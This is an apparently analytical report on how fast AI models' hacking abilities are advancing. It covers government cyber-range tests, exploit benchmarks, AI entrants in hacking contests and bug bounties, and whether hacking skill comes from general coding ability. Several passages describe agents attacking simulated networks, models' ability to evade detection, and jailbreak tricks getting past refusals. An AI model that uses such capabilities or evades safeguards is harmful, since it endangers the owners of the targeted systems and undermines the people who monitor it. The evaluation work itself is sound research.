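AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, to measure what they can do rather than what the public can get them to do. OpenAI's released models have several layers of protection. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who keeps trying might still succeed, since the model didn't refuse the other 8.5%, though OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks some requests by other means.

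The security software on the network's machines reacted automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the agents out. The test therefore did not measure whether the agents could have stayed hidden for the hours or days they needed.

AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows security features that use virtualisation to isolate sensitive data, because they did not work properly inside a simulated network. One of them, Credential Guard, protects login secrets, and its absence may have mattered because the goal of the test was to recover one. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

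The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. An attacker had less to search through, which could have made the task easier, but also fewer careless mistakes to exploit, which could have made it harder. The agents had no internet access. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on it.

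### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had described this kind of danger in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no person involved. The second is to invent a new way of attacking "hardened targets" and carry out the whole attack, when a person has told it only the overall aim.

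The threshold is a conditional prediction that if a model can do these things, releasing it without stronger safeguards risks severe harm. It has no date or probability. OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, and words such as "many" and "hardened" give it some discretion.

OpenAI first treated a model as "High", the level below Critical, in February 2026, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August, after a few days of testing a model in development called Astra, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical. This was the first Critical rating, about seven months after the first High one. On 17 November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as Critical.

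### The evidence from ExploitBench and OpenAI's experts

Part of OpenAI's evidence came from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a public test of exploit writing. It uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a hardened target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws. For each flaw, an AI agent gets a description and the code that fixes it, then has 300 turns to build an exploit.

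Many earlier tests counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley instead check for a ladder of 16 achievements. The agent first makes the browser engine, V8, run the faulty code. It then triggers the flaw, gains limited control over memory inside V8's protective sandbox, extends that control beyond the sandbox, and finally runs code of its own choosing. Programs verify each achievement, partly by setting random challenges that an agent can't pass by guessing or claiming success.

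In May 2026, the eight public models in the study could routinely reach the faulty code and cause crashes. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, ran its own code, on a single flaw and only with OpenAI's scaffold. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws with a plain scaffold. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that by July the leading US models did so on 20 flaws and had an average score of 76.2%, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and never ran its own code. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for Astra.

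The test had become saturated in less than four months. OpenAI doubted the perfect score because the flaws and their fixes were public and could have been in Astra's training data. It built a new version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, on which Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives Astra's score on the new version as 39.0%. If that is right, much of the gap between the two scores may come from Astra's familiarity with the older flaws, although the newer ones could also be harder.

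ExploitBench alone can't establish either condition for the Critical rating, because it gives the agent a known vulnerability. OpenAI also reported more direct evidence on zero-days. During the rebuilt test, Astra found two previously unknown V8 vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit. In expert-led assessments, it built a complete attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user administrator privileges.

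This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in some very well-protected software. It is less clear whether Astra can do this in "many" critical systems, since OpenAI described results for one browser, one operating system and one browser engine. The condition also requires no human intervention, but OpenAI called the assessments "expert-led", so it is unclear how much help the model had.

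The case that the whole-attack condition was met became stronger after the rating. In Zero Energy the agents received only a goal, found their own strategy and reached the end, and AISI judged that this supports OpenAI's view of both models. One objection is that the router mistake removed the beginning of the attack. Another is that a network without defenders is only partly hardened. OpenAI's definition leaves open whether a hardened target must have people guarding it, and a reader who thinks it must would not consider the condition met.

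### FrontierCyber and the question of stealth

Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on real products instead of a simulated company. In its *FrontierCyber* benchmark, agents attack phones, routers, databases and other current software with their normal defences. Each challenge specifies the system, the starting position and the goal, such as reading a protected file, but Irregular plants no vulnerability and doesn't tell the agent where to look. To prove success, the agent must obtain a hidden value that it can reach only by achieving the goal.

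GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular tested both on the same snapshot of the benchmark, because real products change and results from different dates are not comparable. Irregular also reports that Astra found several zero-days that the older model had missed, including one that let an attacker run commands through a widely used database system.

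AISI compared the same two models on Zero Energy, where the success rate went from zero to 100%. Part of the contrast may come from how ranges are scored. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps finishes all of them in only 3% of runs, but at 99% per step it finishes in 72% of runs. Real steps are not independent and agents can retry them, but all-or-nothing scoring on a long task still tends to turn steady improvement into a sudden jump. FrontierCyber spreads its score over hundreds of different targets, so it probably better reflects how much the models' general ability grew. That growth was still large, with two and a half times as many challenges solved.

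Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" class, and Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In one of Irregular's cases, Astra ran its own code in a common browser's engine, but with the browser's sandbox switched off. A complete attack would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's experts, however, reported such an escape. Both findings can be true if the targets, budgets or amount of expert help differed. Together they suggest that Astra can sometimes defeat the strongest defences, but not yet reliably.

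The Elite label deserves some caution. Irregular assigns difficulty before any model attempts a challenge, using features such as the strength of the protections and how closely researchers have already examined the code. The labels below Elite fit Astra's results only roughly and barely predicted those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 14% of easy challenges, 15% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones.

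Irregular's other tests suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker at evading detection. Its average success rose from 27% to 59% on long attack scenarios, from 85% to 100% on short tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning signs that agents left in *AgentCyberRange* suggest a similar problem. Agents in Zero Energy were not penalized for setting off alarms, but a competent security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice Astra and lock it out. AISI has said since April that it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would test stealth properly.

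## AI in live hacking competitions and public bug bounty programmes

AI systems also enter hacking contests and bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their products. Most of these are designed for people, so an AI entrant competes with humans and usually faces new problems, unlike in laboratory ranges. In 2016 the best automated system came last against human teams, but in 2025 an AI system topped the ranking of a large bug bounty platform. That rise is due partly to skill and partly to speed, volume and the choice of event.

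### DARPA's contests of 2016 and 2025

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes seven racks of computers facing one another, with no human operators allowed. Each system had to find flaws in a set of programs, exploit them on its opponents' machines and patch its own copies. The systems used older techniques rather than large language models. One was fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it misbehaves.

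The Cyber Grand Challenge ran for ten hours and 95 rounds, according to techyes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*. Mayhem, a system built by ForAllSecure, a team based at Carnegie Mellon University, pulled ahead in round 10 and won clearly, even though system failures left it with no points in several later rounds. It then played against fourteen human teams in the main capture-the-flag final at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and finished last, although the organisers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format that year.

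DARPA's later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, asked teams to build AI systems that find and fix flaws. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won (The Record, *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition*, 2025). According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems in the final found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted (77%) and patched 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of those.

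DARPA put the cost at about $152 per success, but it probably counted many successes on the same flaw. The systems spent $359,000 on computing and language models, enough for about 2,360 successes at that price, but they found only 72 distinct flaws. That comes to about $5,000 per flaw, patches included. Neither figure covers the teams' two years of work.

The contest is only indirect evidence of how well AI can carry out attacks. The competing systems could read the source code, and proving a flaw usually meant crashing the program, which is far short of taking control of it.

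### AI entrants against human teams in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in several hacking contests meant for people. It solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, one of the hardest events, or in April's DEF CON qualifier. In June it joined about 180 teams from technology companies in an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb. It solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and fell to 39th.

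Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, organised two contests with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Thousands of people took part. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that the AI agents beat most of them. The best agents finished in the top 5% of one contest and the top 10% of the other. Palisade had recruited the AI teams, so the contests were partly tests of AI.

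Palisade then entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three contests not designed for AI. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how staff pasted challenges into ChatGPT or gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ChatGPT sometimes returned a wrong solution, then corrected it when shown the error message. The organisers had written new challenges for each event, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers.

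| Contest | GPT-5's place | Share of active teams it beat |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25th of 368 | 93% |
| CorCTF | 49th of 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43rd of 518 | 92% |

The ASIS event was among the year's highest-rated. GPT-5 finished just below the team then ranked third in the world and just above the one ranked seventh. It was in the top three for a third of the contest.

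Reworr and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that AI now outperforms "93% of human experts" in elite contests. They count a team as active if it solved at least one challenge, and some of those teams were probably students or casual players. GPT-5 solved ten challenges across all three events, so a few solves were enough for a high rank. Its speed advantage over people was also smaller than the times suggest. GPT-5 took 35 minutes on one cryptography challenge, while the fastest team took 25 minutes and the median for teams that solved it was nearly six hours. The teams' times were measured from when the organisers published the challenge, so they include time spent asleep or on other problems.

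People were still ahead at the highest level of competition. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the human team MMM won the 2025 DEF CON final, in which teams attack one another's systems while defending their own.

### Mixed teams in 2026

By 2026 many human teams had their own AI agents. In Hack The Box's 2026 skills benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used them, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that median solve times were falling and that more teams were completing every challenge. Agents may well speed up skilled people, but these figures don't measure that effect, because the strongest teams were also the most likely to use agents.

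ThreatCluster's *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (2026) reports that the South Korean firm AUTOCRYPT won a car-hacking contest at DEF CON in August 2026 with the help of several AI agents, finishing every challenge in 25 of the contest's 50 hours. The firm had come third the year before. Here too, the AI's contribution is unclear, because the improvement could also have come from another year of practice.

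AI entrants without human teammates had weaker results. One placed 18th in the general division of the Codegate final in Seoul in July (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). In a US contest in which college teams defend networks against human attackers, Anthropic fielded up to 32 agents against teams of eight students. The agents came seventh of eleven, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). This fits Chismon's argument that AI should improve faster at attack than at defence. However, two attackers concentrated on the agents while others took on the students, so the ranking is a rough comparison even within this event.

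The spread of AI among contestants also makes it harder to compare an agent with human teams. Reworr and colleagues estimated that at least a quarter of the participants at one 2025 event used AI. An agent that beat 93% of teams that year could place much lower in 2026 without getting any worse, because its rivals now use it too. Some organisers have tried to preserve a human comparison. sylvie, who helped run the RITSEC contest in 2026, describes banning language models outright and enforcing the ban strictly. Another contest, Kalmar, let teams place themselves on a "humans only" scoreboard that carried no prizes.

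### Pwn2Own

Contestants at Pwn2Own win money by using zero-days to take over real, current products. This is closer to a real attack than solving a puzzle is, although no security team is watching the target.

| Event | Zero-days | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, October 2025 | 73 | $1,024,750 |
| Berlin, May 2026 | 47 | $1,298,250 |
| Ireland, October 2026 | 98 | $1,262,000 |

The first row comes from *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025), the second from *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026), and the third from *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026). The Irish event produced a third more zero-days in 2026 than in 2025, but the organisers had changed the product categories and entry rules between the two contests.

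The Zero Day Initiative changed the entry rules for its Pwn2Own hacking contest because too many people wanted to enter. The Berlin event ran out of slots for the first time in the contest's 19 years, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026). For the autumn event, Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) capped entries at 80 and required contestants to have already earned $15,000 from the organisation, with up to ten places for newcomers. The organisation still scheduled more than 60 entries, including more attacks on phones than ever before.

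Trend Micro (2026), the company behind the contest, wrote that Pwn2Own had "unequivocally arrived" in the age of generative AI. A rush of entries is to be expected if AI lets more people build exploits, but the number of entries doesn't show how many depended on AI. Duplicate findings are another possible sign of AI use, because they should become more common if many people use the same models on the same products. Two teams at Berlin broke into Anthropic's Claude Code with flaws that the organisers already knew about.

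The winners' results don't show how much AI contributed either. DEVCORE, a human team, won the Berlin contest with twice as many points as the runner-up. Ikotas Labs won in October by chaining several flaws to take over a Google Pixel 10 phone. Gibson lists the flaws and prizes but not the tools that contestants used.

### How XBOW topped HackerOne's leaderboard

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations. In 2025 the start-up XBOW used the platform to test an AI system that searches web applications for flaws. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the system reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking, and *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) announced that it ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. TechSpot reported that the system's score was nearly 25% higher than its closest human rival's.

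The score, called reputation, is a running total. HackerOne's *Reputation* sets out the current rules, which may differ slightly from those of 2025:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| The programme confirms the flaw ("triaged") or fixes it ("resolved") | +7 |
| The programme pays a bounty | +10 to +50, by size relative to its usual bounties |
| Someone had already reported the flaw ("duplicate") | +2, 0 or −5, depending on timing |
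| The report is "informative" | 0 |
| The report is "not applicable" | −5, or 0 if the hacker withdraws it |
| The report is spam | −10 |

Under these rules, many modest findings can outrank a few excellent ones. Ten flaws that each receive a top-level bounty earn 10 × (7 + 50) = 570 points, while 82 confirmed flaws that receive no bounty earn 82 × 7 = 574.

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Its breakdown of the outcomes adds up to 1,044:

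| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Programmes had accepted 433 reports, which is 41% of the total and 49% of those they had decided on. XBOW says in its post that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. The duplicates may well have described real flaws, though. If they all did, so did 72% of the decided reports.

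The accepted reports would earn up to 3,031 points before any bounties, which is what 53 flaws with top-level bounties would earn. Most of the 303 triaged reports went to programmes that acknowledge flaws but don't necessarily fix them. These programmes often pay nothing, and HackerOne excludes some of them from the score.

HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* introduced two averages because a running total can obscure the quality of a hacker's reports when there are many of them. One of the averages, Signal, is the average reputation per report and runs from −10 to 7. But according to HackerOne's *Signal and Impact*, duplicate and informative reports don't affect Signal. XBOW's figures would therefore give it a Signal of about 6, even with all 36 "not applicable" reports counted against it. Neither the running total nor Signal reflects the time that programme staff spent reading XBOW's 417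 duplicate and informative reports.

People did more of the work than the phrase "fully automated" suggests. XBOW's staff helped to sort through the programmes' rules, and one programme that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. Staff also built a scoring system to pick promising targets, and the security team reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. The acceptance rate therefore reflects both the AI system and its reviewers, and could have been lower without the review.

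The system also worked best on certain types of flaw. XBOW confirmed findings with automated "validators". NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW warning against trusting language models that report a vulnerability. The validator for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, visited the page and checked whether the code ran. These fixed checks are reliable, but they favour flaws that a program can recognise. Waisman wrote that XBOW frees people to look for new classes of flaw and for the "application-specific bugs that matter most", which suggests that the system was weaker at finding those.

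Even so, many of XBOW's findings were serious. Over 90 days, programme owners rated 54 of its reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. That is almost ten reports a day, a third of them high or critical. One finding was a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access product from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and it affected more than 2,000 machines.

XBOW stopped competing for a high place on the leaderboard in August 2025. A year later another AI system, Shinobi, led HackerOne's separate ranking for businesses. Shinobi's makers had hesitated to enter because many AI products had already searched the same targets and might have found the easy flaws. If they were right, reaching first place took more skill in 2026 than in 2025, but the leaderboard does not show this difference.

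Single large bounties are better evidence of skill. In October 2026 Google paid XBOW $250,000 for a complete attack on its Chrome browser, which researchers had built in six days with an OpenAI model (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). Google had paid a bug hunter the same amount for a Chrome flaw in 2025 (Cimpanu, 2025, *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*). Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how another group earned $117,000 from Chrome's programme after three months of part-time work, most of it done with AI tools. People directed both AI-assisted efforts, so these bounties show what experts can do with AI rather than what it can do alone.

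### What a placing measures

A rank compares an entrant with whoever else took part, under limits that organisers usually designed for people. Airbnb's contest capped teams at five people, but such a cap barely constrains software that can run as 32 agents at once. More money also buys more agents and larger token budgets, so a placing is hard to interpret unless the entrant says what it spent. GPT-5's 25th place is impressive partly because anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could use the model.

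An AI agent's ranking also depends on how long the contest lasts. Claude would have come fourth in Airbnb's contest if the event had ended after an hour. Short events favour an agent that solves the easier challenges quickly, because people have less time to catch up by solving the hard ones.

Live events are better evidence than private tests of whether AI can handle problems new to it. Unlike the old challenges that Peters used, those in a live contest usually have no published solutions until the event is over. Outsiders also judge the results. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) based that claim on 104 tasks that XBOW had commissioned, where success meant capturing a flag. On HackerOne, the owners of real systems decided whether XBOW's findings mattered, and they accepted about half of those they had ruled on.

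Private tests are better for measuring growth. AISI can give successive models the same tasks and budget, and it ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times on the same network. Each contest is run only once, and the challenges and competitors change every year, so GPT-5's 25th place in 2025 and the Codegate entrant's 18th in 2026 don't form a trend. Entrants also choose which events to enter and which results to announce. Anthropic published Claude's failures, but a start-up would have little reason to announce that its product came 200th.

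Contests can still provide clear events to forecast, such as whether a team with no human players will win the DEF CON final by August 2028. The forecast would need to define human help, because it is debatable whether GPT-5 played alone when Palisade's staff pasted in the challenges and error messages.

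## Claude Mythos Preview and whether hacking skill is a by-product of general ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected companies and software maintainers, because it considered the model too good at hacking for general release. It also said it had not set out to build a hacking model. If that is true, and true of other developers too, hacking ability will keep growing as long as companies make AI better at ordinary software work.

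### What Mythos Preview could do that Opus 4.6 could not

Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, was good at finding flaws but rarely turned one into a working exploit on its own. In March, Anthropic had described it as "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox component that runs web pages' code, but it produced working exploits for them only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more attempts. These exploits attacked the component running on its own, not the whole browser.

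Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, added results from two university-led tests in May.

| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws | A working exploit | 2 | 181 |
| About 1,000 open-source projects | Full control over what the program does next | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym (898 known flaws) | Running forbidden code through the assigned flaw within two hours | 15 | 157 |
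| ExploitBench (41 known flaws) | Running code of the model's choosing | 0 | 21 |

In the open-source test, Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many simple crashes as Opus 4.6 and had a far larger lead in complete takeovers. Epoch AI concluded from the public evidence that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits but less clearly an advance in finding flaws, which earlier models already did well.

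ExploitGym's main results come from runs with some standard protections switched off. Carlini and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on harder cases, giving it a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and, for more than half of those, wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. But after several thousand scans of the kernel, it had not managed to exploit any flaw from another machine.

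### The by-product argument

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, likewise attributes them to the model's coding and reasoning skills. As a general claim about AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

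1. Hacking draws mostly on general skills, such as reading code, testing guesses, using tools and sticking to a long plan.
2. AI companies train these skills anyway, because customers pay for them.
3. A model that learns them from ordinary work can apply them to hacking.
4. Hacking ability therefore rises whether or not anyone seeks it.

One of Anthropic's cases supports the claim that hacking draws on general skills. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system with no human help after the initial request. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance. The older model seems to have had much of the technical knowledge but not the ability to finish the work alone. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which lagged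 more in working reliably over long tasks and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge.

Few people dispute that companies train these skills for commercial reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which introduces K3's successor, opens with scores for coding and office work.

Most of the disagreement is about how much skill at ordinary work transfers to hacking. A strong version of the thesis holds that specialised training adds almost nothing, while a weaker version holds that hacking ability would still rise without it, but more slowly. The weaker version is enough for most forecasts, because it still implies that hacking ability grows when nobody is aiming for it.

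### How quickly rivals caught up

If general progress produces hacking skill, laboratories with similarly capable models should reach similar hacking skill within months of one another. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, predicted on the day of the announcement that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*). Axios also reported that OpenAI was already finishing one.

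AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 just over three weeks later. The model did almost as well as Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and many people concluded that OpenAI had caught up. Epoch AI found two reasons for doubt. Some of the comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners, and several of the tests were close to saturated. GPT-5.5 was far behind on ExploitBench, which was not close to saturated, so OpenAI had not yet matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, the ability that worried Anthropic most. OpenAI closed that gap by September with Astra. By either measure, it caught up sooner than Graham's minimum of six months.

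Three weeks is too short to train a model in response to a rival's announcement, so OpenAI must have reached this level largely independently. We would expect that if hacking skill is a by-product of general ability, but also if both companies had deliberately trained their models on security tasks.

Other laboratories were further behind. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete an entire attack, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero, according to Epoch AI. Gemini 3 Pro was several months older, and all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates differences between models. Even so, "within months" has fit the two leading companies better than it has fit the whole industry.

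### Do coding and hacking scores rise together?

AISI estimated similar doubling times for hacking and software, at 4.7 and 4.2 months, but other measures can give very different rates. Cheng and colleagues had models attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and added up the money each model could have stolen in simulation. For Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, that total doubled every 0.7 months. The latest version of the test has only 12 cases, and Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to exploit all of them. One more lucrative case can raise the total sharply, so it is weak evidence of how fast general skill is growing.

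Similar growth rates are also weak evidence of a common cause, because many things in AI are growing fast at once. A better test is whether models that are better at coding are also better at hacking. There seems to be no large study of this, but CAISI published scores for seven models when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, and we can use them to roughly calculate the correlation between the two skills. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

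| | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacking web applications) | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Cybench (CTF challenges) | 0.74 | 0.27 |

Scores on both hacking tests correlate more closely with software skill than with academic knowledge, as we would expect if the thesis is right. CVE-Bench scores correlate about as closely with software scores as with scores on the other hacking test, where the correlation is 0.80.

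These figures are imprecise because they come from only seven models. The 95% interval for the 0.88 correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.98. All seven models also scored between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro, a narrow range that makes a correlation harder to measure. Results also depend on the test set-up. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits eight security benchmarks with ten models and examines how choices in running and scoring a test change the scores and the comparisons between models.

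An older study, *DefenderBench* (2025), gives mixed support to the idea that hacking skill is a by-product of general ability. It tested models on a range of security tasks, and larger models generally did better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 63.9, its "mini" version 58.9 and its "nano" version 47.5. But models with added reasoning did no better than their counterparts without it, although Anthropic credits reasoning as one of the general skills behind Mythos Preview's abilities.

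### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill

A direct test of the thesis is to train a model without security material and see how well it hacks. Moonshot came close to this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model learns to carry out tasks. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security content in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

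For the open release, Moonshot removed both but kept general coding tasks. It then gave models recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with protections switched on. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

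| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |

The released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3, so removing the material helped only a little, as the thesis predicts. The effect looks larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

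The test may have been very small. All four scores match a whole number of tasks solved out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18). If there were only 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer without the security material, a difference that could easily be chance. The true effect could be close to zero or considerably larger than 9.5 points. The rise from K3's 7 tasks to the released model's 17 is much less likely to be chance.

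The released model also had some security knowledge from earlier training. Moonshot started from K3, which had already learned from a huge body of text and code, and filtered only the data it added afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a model can become much better at hacking without further security training, but not that it could do so without any. That conclusion also depends on how well Moonshot's filter worked, which outsiders can't check.

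A second comparison from Moonshot fits the thesis poorly. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, only slightly above K3's 55.95%. If hacking ability simply followed coding ability, it would be odd for the coding score to rise by five points and the hacking score by 48. The extra training may have mainly improved persistence, which the exploit test rewards more. The exploit test's all-or-nothing scoring may also have magnified a modest gain. But these explanations make the thesis harder to use, because they mean forecasters can't predict the size of the next jump in hacking from a coding score alone.

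Independent tests confirm that the released model is strong. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with the June successor to Mythos Preview on three new ranges with stronger security measures than AISI's earlier ones. The two models performed about equally well, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level, despite whatever Moonshot removed.

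### The case for specialised training

Some developers train models specifically for security, which suggests that such training helps. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of small models that beat the general models they were built from by 7–14% on average. The two largest also beat OpenAI's much bigger o1 on a set of multiple-choice questions about security threats. These tests mostly measure knowledge, which is easier to add with the right data than the ability to complete a long attack. Microsoft also has a security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as the company's answer to the big security models.

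For a few months, Kimi K3 was a counterexample to the idea that hacking skill comes with general ability. It was one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out in July 2026, but UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind the best models at writing exploits. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason, meaning that Moonshot may have trained K3 on the outputs of stronger models. American models often refuse hacking requests, so their outputs would contain few finished exploits for K3 to learn from. If so, general ability can spread between laboratories faster than hacking ability.

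Some hacking skills have also not improved with the rest. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was hardly better at evading detection than GPT-5.6 Sol, despite large gains elsewhere. Ordinary programming gives a model little practice at staying hidden, so general training may not teach evasion.

The hardest problem is that outsiders don't know what went into the training. Anthropic says it did not "explicitly" train Mythos Preview for these abilities, but the training could still have included a lot of security material in ordinary code, as well as practice at fixing vulnerabilities, which also teaches a model to recognise them. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained Kimi K3.1 Pro to hack. Even if that is so, Moonshot rewarded the model for security tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has not published a comparison like Moonshot's, so its explanation for Mythos Preview is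 plausible but untested.

### If the thesis is mostly right

The evidence fits the weaker version of the thesis better than the strong one. General progress seems to be enough to raise hacking ability a long way, and security training adds to it. Forecasters can therefore use software benchmarks, which testers publish more often than hacking results, as an early indicator, but the timing will be rough. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend for hacking, and K3.1 Pro's jump in hacking ability would not have shown up in its coding score.

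A developer's promise to filter its training data should change a forecast only slightly. K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3. At the pace of improvement between them, the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up equal roughly two to four weeks of progress. That estimate assumes the 9.5 points are a real effect. Removing security material from the start of training might have a larger effect.

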